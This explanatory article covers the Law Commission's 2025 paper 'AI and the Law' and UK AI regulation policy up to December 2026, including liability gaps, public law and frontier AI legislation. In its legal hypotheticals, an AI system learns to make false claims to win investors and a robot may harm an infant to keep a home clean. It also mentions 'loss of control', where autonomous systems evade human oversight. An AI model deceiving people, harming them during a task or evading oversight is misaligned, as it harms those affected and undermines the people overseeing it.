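# The Law Commission's AI and the Law paper and UK AI regulation policy

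## What the Law Commission is and what its 2025 paper covers

*AI and the Law* is a discussion paper published on 31 July 2025 by the Law Commission, the independent statutory body that reviews the law of England and Wales and recommends reforms. It discusses the legal problems that artificial intelligence may cause, in particular the "liability gap", where an AI system causes harm but no person or company is legally liable for it. At the time, the United Kingdom had no general AI statute, and governments since 2023 had left the oversight of AI to existing regulators. This was still the case in early December 2026.

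*AI and the Law* was intended to make more people aware of the legal issues and to take a step towards identifying the areas most in need of reform. The Law Commission made no proposals in it, which MLex, in *UK Law Commission highlights AI's impact on law, potential remedies* (2025), noted as a departure from its typical papers. It is therefore wrong to cite the paper as a recommendation for or against an AI statute. The main text is 23 pages long, while the Commission's 2022 consultation paper on digital assets ran to 529 pages.

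### How the Law Commission works

Parliament created the Law Commission in 1965 and gave it the duty to keep all the law of England and Wales under review. (Scotland has its own commission.) Five Commissioners lead it: a senior judge as chair and four specialists, who cover property and family law, criminal law, commercial and common law, and public law. The Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for justice, appoints them. *Inside Modern Law Reform* (2023), the Law Commission's account of its methods, puts the staff at about 70, most of them working across more than 20 projects.

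Law Commission projects usually come from the programme of work it agrees with the Lord Chancellor every few years, or from ministers, who can refer single topics between programmes. Either way, the Commission wants a formal statement that the government seriously intends to reform the law in that area. It turns down projects it considers "political", meaning those that legal analysis cannot settle, but it does not reject a project just for being controversial. For example, it worked on surrogacy but left the question of whether to permit surrogacy at all to the government.

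After some early research, the Law Commission publishes a consultation paper in which it explains the current law, argues that the law has problems, makes provisional proposals and invites responses, typically over three months. It then publishes a final report with recommendations and sometimes a draft bill. Under a timetable the Commission and the government agreed in 2010, the responsible minister gives an interim response within six months of the report and a final one within a year. These responses don't change the law, because only Parliament, or the Senedd in Wales, can decide to implement a recommendation, according to the Law Commission's *How we work* page.

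The most recent reform of arbitration law took more than four years from request to commencement. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Report on the implementation of Law Commission recommendations* (2026), ministers asked for a review in March 2021, and the Law Commission consulted twice and reported in September 2023. The resulting Act came into force on 1 August 2025, the day after *AI and the Law* appeared. Some reports do not lead to a change in the law. In April 2021 the Law Commission published a report and a draft bill on when consumers become the owners of goods they buy, but the government of the day decided against the change.

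A discussion paper raises questions and comes before all of this. The 2010 timetable covers only reports, so no minister had to respond to *AI and the Law*. The paper matters in practice because of the projects that might follow it. The Law Commission already had a project under way on autonomous aircraft and another pending on product liability. The product liability project produced provisional proposals in October 2026.

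### Who wrote it

The Law Commission credits a central team of three staff for the paper. Laura Burgoyne managed the team, Michael Workman was the lead lawyer, on secondment from the law firm Steptoe, and Saiba Ahuja was a research assistant. The Commission thanks seven other people by name and does not single out any Commissioner. It says all five Commissioners agree every formal document before it is issued, so the paper is best read as the institution's work.

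*AI and the Law* does not credit Professor Sarah Green, who became Commissioner for commercial and common law, the post closest to questions of private liability, in January 2020. The Law Commission announced in *Professor Penney Lewis reappointed as Commissioner* that Green would step down from September 2024, ten months before the paper came out. Her parting statement mentioned trade documents, digital assets and arbitration, but not AI. David Hertzell led the team in the interim, and the Law Commission then named Professor Solène Rowan as Green's successor. Rowan's term runs from 8 September 2025 to 7 September 2030, according to the government notice *Appointment of Law Commissioners to the Law Commission* (2025). Green is now a professor at the University of Bristol and an independent arbitrator, according to SCL's profile *Sarah Green*.

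Green does not appear to have commented publicly on the Law Commission's paper. However, she and Workman were in an expert group that Lavy, Munden and colleagues consulted when drafting *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. They drafted it for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a body set up to promote the UK's legal systems for technology disputes. The Law Gazette reported their conclusion that the common law can largely cope with AI harms, though proving causation may be a problem. This conclusion does not establish Green's view of the Law Commission's paper.

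### Regulation and liability

Regulation consists of rules for how firms must behave before harm occurs, and a public body usually enforces them. For example, if an NHS hospital uses an AI system to read chest x-rays, a regulator might require the developer, which builds the system, to test it before sale. It might also require the hospital, which is the deployer because it uses the system, to have a radiologist check the results. Liability law applies after harm occurs, and determines who must pay compensation or face punishment if, for instance, the system misses a tumour.

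Liability and regulation can partly, but not fully, substitute for each other. A developer that fears a lawsuit may test carefully without an inspector telling it to, and a good safety rule may prevent an injury for which no court would have held anyone liable. But a regulator's fine does not usually compensate the patient, and the threat of a lawsuit deters little if patients can rarely prove what went wrong. The distinction matters when comparing the Law Commission with the government because most of the discussion paper is about liability, while most of the government's AI policy is about regulation.

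The paper covers three branches of law, and the same hospital can run into each of them:

- **Private law** deals with claims between people or organisations. The patient with the missed tumour sues the hospital or the developer for negligence, and must prove the case on the balance of probabilities.
- **Criminal law** deals with prosecution and punishment. A salesman who lied about the system's test results to win the contract might face a fraud charge, and the prosecution would have to prove his guilt beyond reasonable doubt, including his state of mind.
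- **Public law** governs how public bodies use their powers. If the hospital lets the system's scores decide who gets treated first, a patient can ask a court to review whether it made that decision lawfully. She need not show that anyone injured her.

The Law Commission's public law team also works on regulatory regimes, and the Commission's earlier work on automated vehicles included designing one.

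### The paper's themes

The Law Commission uses the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's definition of AI. Roughly, an AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The Law Commission is interested in how modern systems differ from older software, which followed rules its programmers had written.

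The first difference is autonomy and adaptiveness. An autonomous system pursues an objective with little or no human input, and an adaptive one learns, so its outputs change over time. The Law Commission's example is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which played a move that baffled expert observers but later proved sound. People and companies are also autonomous and adaptive, but a claimant can sue them and the state can prosecute them. An AI system has no legal personality, so a court must find a person or company behind it. The court may fail to do so because nobody can show what caused the harm, nobody had the guilty state of mind an offence requires, or too many firms were involved in the system. The Law Commission says that these gaps in liability may never materialise, and that some may be acceptable, since plenty of harm caused by humans leads to no liability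 either.

The opacity of AI systems makes these problems worse. Developers treat the details of their systems as trade secrets, and even with full access, experts often cannot explain why a model produced a given output. The patient with the missed tumour would probably need an expensive expert witness, who might be refused access to the data.

In discussing oversight and reliance, the Law Commission considers the people who use AI. A lawyer who files a document citing court decisions that an AI system invented has breached a clear duty to check. It is harder to say when the doctor in the x-ray case could reasonably overrule a system that recommends chemotherapy. There is evidence that AI outperforms doctors on some diagnostic tests, so a doctor might conceivably be negligent for ignoring it. The Law Commission then asks who should set such duties: the courts case by case, regulators and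 industry bodies through guidance, or Parliament through comprehensive AI legislation. The paper leaves this question open and goes no further into the argument over an AI statute.

The last theme, training and data, covers copyright, data protection and bias. The paper's example of bias is an American healthcare algorithm that selected patients for extra care, using past spending as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients were often sicker than white patients with the same past spending, so too few very sick Black patients qualified. Researchers could find and correct the fault because they knew which measure the algorithm used. They might not have been able to do so with an opaque machine-learning system.

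### The public law part

The paper covers public law as well as gaps in civil and criminal liability. The Law Commission gives public law several pages and suggests that the opacity of AI systems may be a particular problem there. A public body must generally follow a fair procedure, avoid bias, and weigh all the relevant considerations and no irrelevant ones. In a spousal visa application, for example, the couple's relationship status is relevant but the applicant's hair colour is not. A court can ask a human official what she took into account, but if an AI system made the decision, it may be impossible to establish that hair colour played no part.

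Putting a human in charge does not necessarily fix this. An official who relies on a flawed output may make an unlawful decision without knowing it, and people tend to stop checking automated systems that are usually right. Another legal doctrine prohibits public bodies from "fettering" their discretion by applying a policy rigidly, whatever the individual circumstances. An official who approves whatever the system recommends could be breaching it.

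When the law requires a public body to give reasons for a decision, they must be good enough for the person affected to understand the decision and judge whether to challenge it. A body that cannot explain its AI system's output may be unable to meet that standard. The Law Commission also raises a problem under the Children Act 1989, which requires local authorities to house certain children in need. Whether this duty applies can depend on a young person's age. Courts give some deference to a social worker's estimate of that age, but it is unclear how much, if any, they should give to an opaque AI system's estimate.

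The visa and age examples are hypothetical, but the endnotes contain real English cases in which the existing law worked. In 2018 the High Court ruled against the Legal Aid Agency for refusing to disclose the calculator behind a fee offer. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found a police force's use of facial recognition unlawful, partly because the force had not taken reasonable steps to check it for racial or gender bias. Both bodies had failed to do something they could have done. The harder case is a public body that is willing to explain itself but can't. The Law Commission notes the objection that people are opaque too, since nobody asks officials to explain what happened in their brains. That objection has some force, but an official can be cross-examined, and the Law Commission considers a model's account of its own reasoning not necessarily reliable.

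### Legal personality for AI

Many of these difficulties exist partly because nobody can sue or prosecute an AI system. The Law Commission therefore ends its paper with what it calls a "potentially radical" option, giving some AI systems legal personality. Legal Futures put this option in its headline, *Law Commission raises "radical" option of granting AI legal personality*. The law already treats companies as legal persons, and it has extended forms of personality to Indian temples and a New Zealand river.

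The Law Commission gives three reasons for granting AI systems legal personality. It could fill liability gaps, it could encourage innovation by separating developers from liability, and it might even lead AI systems to behave safely, if they came to avoid liability as people do. On the other hand, developers could use their systems as "liability shields". A system would also need money or assets of its own to pay a judgment against it, which would be complicated to arrange. The innovation argument and the "liability shields" objection describe the same effect. Protecting the developer leaves the injured person to claim against the AI system, so much would depend on whether the law required someone to fund it.

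If AI systems could have legal personality, Parliament would have to decide which ones qualify, perhaps by their autonomy, awareness or intentionality, and whether their owners should have limited liability as shareholders do. Courts would also need a standard of care for systems that are better than professionals at some tasks and worse at others. The Law Commission thought that no system available in mid-2025 clearly warranted legal personality, but it expected the option to attract more attention as the technology advanced.

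### Government policy in the paper

The Law Commission discusses the government's AI policy only briefly. In the introduction, it cites the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 as evidence that ministers want to take advantage of AI's benefits. It also mentions the government's 2025 agreements with the developers Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to explore more investment in AI and greater use of it. The government reached the OpenAI agreement ten days before the paper came out. The main statement of how the UK regulates AI is the previous government's February 2024 response to the consultation on its White Paper, which the Law Commission cites only by title and date in an endnote.

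The Law Commission describes the British approach without assessing it. It does not say whether existing regulators are enough, and it spends more words on the timetable of the European Union's AI Act than on British policy. It comes closest to commenting when it describes a government copyright proposal as "controversial", but it takes no side on the proposal, which would let developers mine protected works unless the rights holder objects.

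## The government's case for relying on existing regulators

The Law Commission did not assess the government's approach, which dates from March 2023. That month, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a White Paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which then led on AI. Labour took office in July 2024 and kept the core of the policy, which was to rely on existing regulators.

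However, ministers' reason for not legislating on the most powerful models has changed. In 2023 they thought it was too early to know what rules to write. By December 2026 they considered the risks serious and urgent, but feared that the UK would lose access to models built abroad if it passed its own law.

### The 2023 White Paper

DSIT defined AI by its adaptivity and autonomy. The Law Commission later traced possible liability gaps to much the same two features. Adaptivity can make a system's outputs hard to explain, and autonomy can make it hard to say who is responsible for them. DSIT avoided a rigid legal definition because it expected one to become outdated quickly and was not writing rules for particular technologies.

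DSIT had already connected these features with liability. In one of its examples, an automated triage system gives a patient incorrect medical advice, and unclear liability might affect the patient's ability to get redress.

The White Paper set five principles for regulators to apply within their existing remits:

- Safety, security and robustness: AI systems should work reliably and securely throughout their lives, and the organisations responsible should keep assessing and managing the risks.
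- Appropriate transparency and explainability: the relevant people should know when and why an organisation is using AI, and be able to understand its decisions to a degree that matches the risk.
- Fairness: AI systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
- Accountability and governance: there should be effective oversight of AI systems, with clear lines of accountability from developer to deployer.
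- Contestability and redress: where appropriate, people should be able to challenge an AI decision or outcome that harms them or creates a material risk of harm.

Contestability and redress is the principle closest to the Law Commission's subject. Contesting a decision means having someone review it, and redress means putting the harm right, for example by correcting the decision or paying compensation. DSIT expected regulators to clarify existing routes and to encourage firms to offer accessible ones, including informal channels. But it said its approach "will not create new rights or new routes to redress at this stage". The principle might give the patient whose tumour the x-ray system missed a clearer complaints procedure, but if she sued, she would have the same negligence claim as before and the same difficulty proving it.

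The principles had no statutory force. DSIT expected to introduce a duty on regulators to have "due regard" to them when parliamentary time allowed, but said it would not do so if monitoring showed that the duty was unnecessary. The duty would have bound only regulators, not companies. Parliament had not enacted it by December 2026.

### Why existing regulators

The case for this arrangement is that the same technology can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. A customer service chatbot for an online clothes shop does not need the same rules as a similar chatbot used in medical diagnosis. DSIT pointed out that even within critical infrastructure, some uses of AI are fairly low risk, such as spotting superficial scratches on machinery. A law that classified whole sectors or technologies as high risk would misclassify many uses. A regulator that already knows hospitals or banks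 can judge each use individually, and can also weigh the harm from not using AI, which may be serious if the system would have caught a disease earlier.

DSIT argued that a new cross-sector AI regulator would add complexity and probably conflict with existing expert regulators. Existing law also already applies to AI. The Equality Act prohibits discrimination whether or not an algorithm is involved, data protection law requires fair processing of personal data, and product safety law applies to many goods that contain AI. DSIT also worried about small firms, which would find it hardest to work out a complicated set of new obligations, and about fixing rules in statute while the technology was still changing fast.

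DSIT was fairly open about the weaknesses of the existing system. It called the law on AI a "complex patchwork" and acknowledged that some risks fall between regulators' remits and that some regulators lacked AI expertise. It proposed central functions inside government to monitor risks, coordinate regulators and find gaps. Ministers could then fill a gap by changing a regulator's remit or passing a targeted law. Self-driving vehicles were the model case. Road safety law works by licensing human drivers, so regulators could not adapt it on their own. Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, after several years of work by the Law Commission and its Scottish counterpart. The pro-innovation approach therefore allows for AI legislation, including on liability, as long as it deals with a specific problem.

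### What ministers said about liability

"It is too soon to make decisions about liability", DSIT wrote in the White Paper, describing the issue as complex and rapidly evolving. It proposed no changes to how liability is allocated along the supply chain, but promised to consult lawyers and technicians and to consider intervening if existing law proved to allocate responsibility unfairly or ineffectively. It said it was unclear whether consumer rights law would adequately protect people who buy AI-based products, or how tort law (which includes negligence) might fill any gap.

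DSIT's rule of thumb for the AI supply chain was that legal responsibility should fall on those best able to identify, assess and mitigate the risks. It thought that making a business liable for a system it uses but did not develop could put businesses off AI, while putting too much responsibility on the developers of foundation models (general-purpose models that other firms adapt) would hamper innovation, since they can't foresee every use. But the rule was mainly about who should comply with the five principles, and it left open who should compensate an injured person. The principles had no legal force, so a claimant could not sue anyone merely for breaching them.

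The government's consultation on the White Paper drew 409 written responses. DSIT reported in its reply, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), that most of those who answered the question did not think applying the principles through existing law would allocate legal responsibility fairly and effectively. Most also thought the existing routes to redress were inadequate, because AI harms can be hard to identify and litigation is expensive. But respondents did not agree on who should be liable, and DSIT concluded there was "no easy answer".

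The 2024 response uses a fictional accountancy firm, Count Your Pennies Ltd, to illustrate the problem. The firm buys a recruitment tool from a British supplier, which built it on a foreign company's foundation model. The model learned from biased employment records, and the tool rejects a clearly suitable candidate, Ms Smith, who brings a discrimination claim. DSIT explained that the law commonly holds the last actor in the chain liable, in this case the accountancy firm, and sometimes the supplier directly above it. Under equality law in particular, it can be difficult to hold anyone but the deployer liable.

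Ms Smith can still claim against the accountancy firm, so this is not a liability gap in the Law Commission's sense. But the firm may have had no good way to detect the bias, and the company best placed to fix it has little legal reason to do so. DSIT titled the example "Liability as a barrier to AI adoption in the UK". It was concerned about both people like Ms Smith and businesses that might avoid AI for fear of liability.

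DSIT made one concession, accepting that developers of "highly capable general-purpose" systems, roughly what ministers now call frontier AI, had the least clear legal responsibilities of anyone in the supply chain, and that regulating each use of AI separately might leave them unaccountable. As a "first step" towards allocating accountability and liability fairly, it was considering binding requirements on these developers, such as duties on transparency, risk management and corporate governance. It suggested that these might apply above thresholds based on the computing power used in training and on tests of a model's capabilities. The government was therefore considering regulation first, and DSIT listed whether civil or criminal liability law needed updating among its questions for later work.

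The department said it would be prepared to legislate only if existing safeguards were inadequate, voluntary measures were unreliable and existing legal powers were insufficient. Ministers would also have to be confident that a law could reduce the risks significantly without unduly dampening innovation and competition. In the meantime, the department relied on agreements with companies and on testing by the new AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), which it stressed was not a regulator. But it expected every country to need legislation eventually, "once understanding of risk has matured".

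### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

Labour's main statement on AI in its first year in government, the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, was about growth. The technology investor Matt Clifford wrote the plan for the government, which published it in January 2025 and agreed to take forward all 50 of its recommendations. The plan aims to build the foundations for AI (computing power, data, skills and suitable regulation), spread its use through public services and business, and give Britain leading AI companies of its own.

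Clifford treated the existing approach to regulation as an advantage worth preserving. He recommended that the government fund regulators to build AI expertise, and that the departments sponsoring them include safe AI innovation in their strategic guidance. He also wanted regulators to run more sandboxes, in which firms try out new products under supervision, and to report each year on how they had enabled AI-driven innovation and growth. Such reports would measure regulators mainly on opportunity, although the White Paper had asked them to balance opportunity against risk.

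The plan does not address who should compensate people harmed by AI. It mentions liability only briefly, in an idea for what to do if regulators prove too slow. A central body could license pilot AI products, override sector rules for them and take on liability for the related risks. This would have given people injured in a pilot a defendant able to pay compensation, but it would not have helped people injured by products on general sale.

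### The frontier AI bill

The Labour government set out its plans for the parliamentary session in the King's Speech of July 2024. It said it would seek to legislate to place requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models, but it did not name a bill.

Ministers originally had in mind a short bill requiring companies to hand over large models for testing by AISI, the Guardian reported in June 2025. They held it back, partly to stay in step with the Trump administration and partly because they feared regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, now wanted a more comprehensive bill that would also cover copyright, and it would not be ready before the next King's Speech.

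That speech, on 13 May 2026, contained no AI bill, but it did include a Regulating for Growth Bill, with powers to temporarily relax some rules for firms testing new products. The frontier AI bill, by contrast, would have added obligations for a handful of very large developers. Both bills are consistent with the 2024 response, in which DSIT wanted flexible rules for most uses of AI and considered binding rules for the most powerful models.

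### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

By autumn 2026 ministers were speaking about AI with much more alarm. Andy Burnham was now prime minister, and his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, attended cabinet. The government was still struggling to agree how far AI rules should go, according to the openDemocracy report *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 8 October 2026).

Narayan answered four days later in a speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). "We will legislate wherever necessary", he said, but he added that the government would not look to law alone. His model was the factory inspectorate of 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in mills, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The inspectorate began modestly, with four inspectors for thousands of mills.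 Narayan drew the lesson that expert institutions matter as much as statutes, and presented AISI, with its more than 100 technical specialists, as one of them. This is a good argument for funding AISI. But the factory inspectors had legal powers to enter mills and enforce the rules, and AISI has no such powers over developers. Narayan was therefore making a request when he told companies not to release systems they could not adequately control, as quoted in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

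He was referring to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords. The bill tightens cyber security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extends them to data centres and managed IT providers, and requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament on the day of the speech, Narayan (2026) said the government was considering how the regime could also deal with AI cyber risks and "loss of control", where an autonomous system evades human oversight. One possibility was a way to identify and report near misses.

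The government tabled an amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* said the amendment was meant to help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Secondary legislation (the detailed rules ministers make under an Act) and consultation with industry would follow.

Smith (2026) read the clause as going much further in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical opinion piece for UnHerd. Smith wrote that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require developers to test their models and penalise those that refused. On this reading, the bill could cover foreign developers because of who their customers were. For example, a developer might count as a critical supplier if an energy company used its model. Smith also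 complained that the government had introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving Parliament little time to examine it.

The two descriptions are compatible, because a clause with a modest stated purpose can still give ministers wide powers. Much will depend on the secondary legislation. On Smith's reading, the clause is the closest the government has come to statutory power over frontier developers. The bill would still be a law about cyber security and essential services, not a general AI statute, and its described purposes do not include compensating people harmed by AI. It had not passed by 30 November, when the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) said that the government "will pass" it and would table a further amendment committing ministers to review whether the new rules should cover government services.

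### Burnham, Reynolds and access to foreign models

Burnham made that commitment while appearing before the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question the prime minister on policy. He sent the committee a two-page letter, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026), on the same day. He warned that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point", at which systems could improve themselves without human direction in ways that people might not be able to control. He wanted to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI.

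The Prime Minister's Office said the compact would have four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors. At home, Burnham announced an AI cabinet committee, which he would chair, and offered companies AISI's help with independent evaluation, but he did not announce a frontier AI bill.

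The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, explained why on the BBC on 6 December, rejecting calls to make independent testing of frontier models before release a legal duty. His argument, pieced together from press reports of the interview, runs as follows:

1. Companies in the United States and China build the leading models, and Britain depends on them.
2. If Britain imposed a legal duty on those companies, it might lose access to their models.
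3. No single country can pass an effective law on its own, so international agreement should come first.

Reynolds said that frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), and this is largely right. The main complication is Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London and which DSIT called "a UK-based business" in 2023. But its parent company is American, so a British government could not count on controlling where its models go. EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026) also reports him saying that Britain relies on sector-based oversight of AI. This is the 2023 policy, and it is easier to defend for a hospital or bank in Britain than for a developer in California.

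The government's case depends mostly on the claim about losing access. Reynolds said the challenge would come if Britain took a legal step and "as a result of that, lost access to the frontier models", as quoted in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026). British businesses and public bodies, including those defending against cyber attacks, want new models as soon as they come out. AISI wants them earlier, to test them before release, and Constantin cites a Guardian report that officials fear it could lose this early access if a new regulator is created. The fear is plausible, since Narayan said in October that the government had spent weeks working with developers and the US government "to retain access" for AISI, which suggests that ministers did not take that access for granted.

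There is less evidence on how a law would affect ordinary commercial access. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. The EU has an AI statute and Britain doesn't, so the figures are consistent with regulation reducing access somewhat. But the difference is only four percentage points, other EU rules may explain part of it, and companies held back some releases from Britain even without a statute. The figures also don't show how companies would respond to a duty to submit models for testing, which many already do voluntarily. Reynolds's claim is plausible, but he would need better evidence to show that the loss of access would be large.

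Reynolds's argument is also hard to reconcile with the government's own amendment. If Smith is right about the cyber clause, ministers asked Parliament for a power to require testing by foreign developers, seven weeks before Reynolds argued that a legal duty to test could drive them away. Smith used Reynolds's argument against the clause. Ministers could reply that a reserve power limited to essential services is less likely to deter developers than a blanket duty to test before every release.

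Reynolds objected to the legal duty, not to testing itself. Burnham wants independent checks in the Manchester Compact, and the head of MI6 had called the same week for testing before release to become the norm. If the United States and China both signed an international agreement, developers would gain little by avoiding Britain. But Reynolds described much of the AI race as great power competition between those two countries, so an early agreement seems unlikely. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, replied that Parliament can already set terms for AI sold in Britain. An agreement between governments would not by itself bind OpenAI or Anthropic in British law, so Parliament would probably still have to legislate.

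## The Law Commission's case that liability law may leave gaps

*AI and the Law* is mostly about who is liable when an AI system harms someone. A legal duty to test models before release, which Reynolds rejected in December 2026, would not settle that question, because a well-tested system can still cause harm. Since nobody can sue or prosecute an AI system, a court has to find a person or company to hold responsible. The Law Commission argues that autonomy, opacity and long supply chains may each allow a potential defendant to avoid liability.

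A liability gap arises only if none of the parties who might be liable for a harm is held liable. The Law Commission expects this to be more likely with highly autonomous and adaptive systems than with predictable ones, and it uses hypothetical cases to show how it could happen.

### The robot that injures an infant

A company sells a domestic robot that cleans and does minor maintenance without supervision. Its developers designed it to recognise people and avoid hurting them, followed all applicable standards, and ran an enormous number of tests in which it never harmed anyone. Then one of the robots injures an infant while cleaning, and nobody knows why. It may have mistaken the child for rubbish, or it may have calculated that the home would stay cleaner if the child could not make a mess.

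In the negligence claim the Law Commission considers, the family must show that a defendant owed the child a duty of care, that it breached the duty by failing to take reasonable care, and that the breach caused the injury. To prove factual causation, the family must show that the injury would not have happened "but for" the breach, which is hard if nobody knows why the robot acted as it did. To prove legal causation, they must show that the harm was a reasonably foreseeable consequence of the breach. A defendant might also argue that the robot's unpredicted behaviour was an intervening cause, a separate event that breaks the link between the defendant's conduct and the injury.

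The foreseeability argument is weaker than it looks, because even a very small risk can be reasonably foreseeable and nobody has to foresee exactly how the harm will happen. It is probably enough to foresee that a robot moving around the same rooms as an infant might hurt the infant somehow. The Law Commission also sees a possible problem with the test being too easy to meet. If people should expect unexpected outcomes from AI, every harm it causes might count as foreseeable, and the test would no longer filter out any claims.

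The claim is more likely to fail on breach. Negligence law requires only reasonable care, so developers who took all reasonable precautions would not be liable even for an injury they could foresee. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the testing was good enough. In a real case the family's lawyers would challenge that, perhaps by asking how often anyone had tested the robot around crawling babies. But they would need the company's records and an expert to interpret them.

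### The AI system that misleads investors

Section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012 makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly make a false statement, either in order to induce someone to enter into certain financial agreements or while being reckless about whether it may do so. In the Law Commission's example, a company lets an AI system handle all its communications with investors, and no employee reads the messages before they go out. The system learns that investors are more likely to sign if it makes false claims about the company's products, so it starts making them.

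The prosecution would struggle to prove knowledge, because nobody at the company knew of any particular false statement. Recklessness requires that the defendant was aware of a risk and took it unreasonably. The company could say that it had not foreseen this risk, or that the system's training and testing had made the risk seem remote.

A company also has no mind of its own, so the prosecution generally has to attribute a real person's state of mind to it. Under the traditional test, that person must represent the company's "directing mind and will". Since 2023 a senior manager's offence has been enough to make the company liable for certain economic crimes, and a company can be guilty of failing to prevent a fraud by an employee or other relevant person. These reforms widen the set of people whose conduct counts against the company, but they still require a human to have committed an offence.

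The example is probably less favourable to the company than the Law Commission suggests. The Law Commission says elsewhere in the paper that AI systems are well known to "hallucinate", or produce false information. A finance director who let a language model write to investors unsupervised could hardly claim not to know that it might write something false. The dispute would then be about whether it was reasonable to take that risk without checking any of the messages. The Law Commission also cites an academic, Dsouza, who thinks criminal law can cope with AI, at least in the medium term.

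### The diagnosis system with several suppliers

A healthcare provider hires a contractor to build an AI system that diagnoses patients. The contractor takes a foundation model from one company and fine-tunes it, meaning it trains the model further for this task. A specialist firm helps the provider prepare the data, and a software company writes the program around the model. The system then harms a patient, for example by missing a tumour.

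The provider probably owes the patient a duty of care, since it is treating her. But if it used the system as intended and otherwise acted reasonably, it was not negligent. The mistake may lie with one of the other firms, and it is unclear which of them, if any, owed her a duty. Courts consider how close a defendant was to the victim and how much control it had over the harm, and here these factors point to different firms. The provider is close to the patient and could stop using the system, but had little say in its design. The firm that prepared the data never dealt with her, but may have greatly influenced the result.

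Even if the law gave her a clear defendant, the system's opacity might stop the patient from proving why it went wrong.

A hospital can sometimes owe a "non-delegable" duty, which makes it liable for a contractor's carelessness as well as its own. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) expanded its discussion of these duties in the final version of its statement on AI harms, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). If such a duty covered the work of software suppliers, the patient could sue the hospital without showing which supplier owed her a duty, but she would still have to prove that somebody had been careless.

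### How serious the gaps are

The Law Commission says the outcome depends on the facts and the type of harm, and it does not claim that any of these gaps exists. It points out that the law has dealt with long supply chains before. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a woman drank ginger beer from a bottle that contained a snail. The House of Lords held that the manufacturer could owe her a duty of care even though she had no contract with it, and the modern law of negligence grew out of that decision. If a gap does exist, the Law Commission would ask whether it is unsatisfactory given the reasons for imposing liability.

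The UKJT was more confident and saw no need for a special AI liability regime, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). The Law Gazette quoted a speaker on the statement who said the gap was more theoretical than real, because in practice somebody has usually decided to use the AI system and the claimant can sue that person. The UKJT also thinks the "but for" test will generally work, according to Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*. Where it doesn't, courts can, for example, ask whether the breach materially contributed to the harm, as Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) notes.

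However, the same speaker accepted that AI might cause harm even where the decision to use it was reasonable. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains that without fault, the injured person bears the loss. In the robot case, that would be the infant. The UKJT and the Law Commission therefore seem to agree that a blameless developer would not be liable in negligence. They differ mainly on how concerning this is. The UKJT's statement is not binding, and Pinsent Masons observes that courts have so far examined few cases of AI harm.

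Replacing an employee with an AI system can leave an injured person with fewer parties to sue. If a cleaner carelessly injures a child while working, the cleaner's employer is normally liable too, however well it trained and supervised the cleaner. This is called vicarious liability. The UKJT concluded that it does not apply to an AI system, because an AI system cannot commit a legal wrong. The Law Commission is right that much harm caused by humans also goes uncompensated, but a child injured by a careless human cleaner usually would be compensated.

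### The insurance argument

The Law Commission also thinks legal uncertainty could hold back the technology. A company that cannot tell when it will be liable may have trouble buying insurance, and without insurance some projects will not start. If an uninsured project harms someone, the victim may get nothing or have to rely on public money. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) similarly says that a sound liability regime gives businesses and users more confidence by letting insurers price the risks of emerging technologies.

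The government's concern that liability could put businesses off AI is plausible, but the 2025 paper gives no example of a project that stalled for lack of insurance cover. Law360's *Architects Face Liability Risks Over AI Design Reliance* offers some support. It reports legal experts saying that AI is changing how professional indemnity insurers judge risk among architects, but this falls short of showing that insurers refuse to cover them.

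The argument also supports clear rules more than generous ones. Insurers could price the risk if developers always had to pay, and would have no claims to price if developers never had to. The case for compensating the infant therefore has to rest on other grounds, such as fairness or the developer's ability to prevent the next accident.

### The Consumer Protection Act 1987

Parliament has already removed the need to prove that anyone was at fault for many products. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes the producer of a defective product strictly liable for damage caused by the defect, along with any company that puts its own brand on the product and whoever imported it into the United Kingdom. In some cases the supplier is liable too. A product is defective if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect. The claimant need not be the buyer, but must prove the defect and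 show that it caused the damage.

The Act covers death, personal injury and some damage to property. It does not cover purely financial loss. Which?'s *Consumer Protection Act 1987* explains that the Act also excludes damage to the product itself, damage to business property and property claims below £275.

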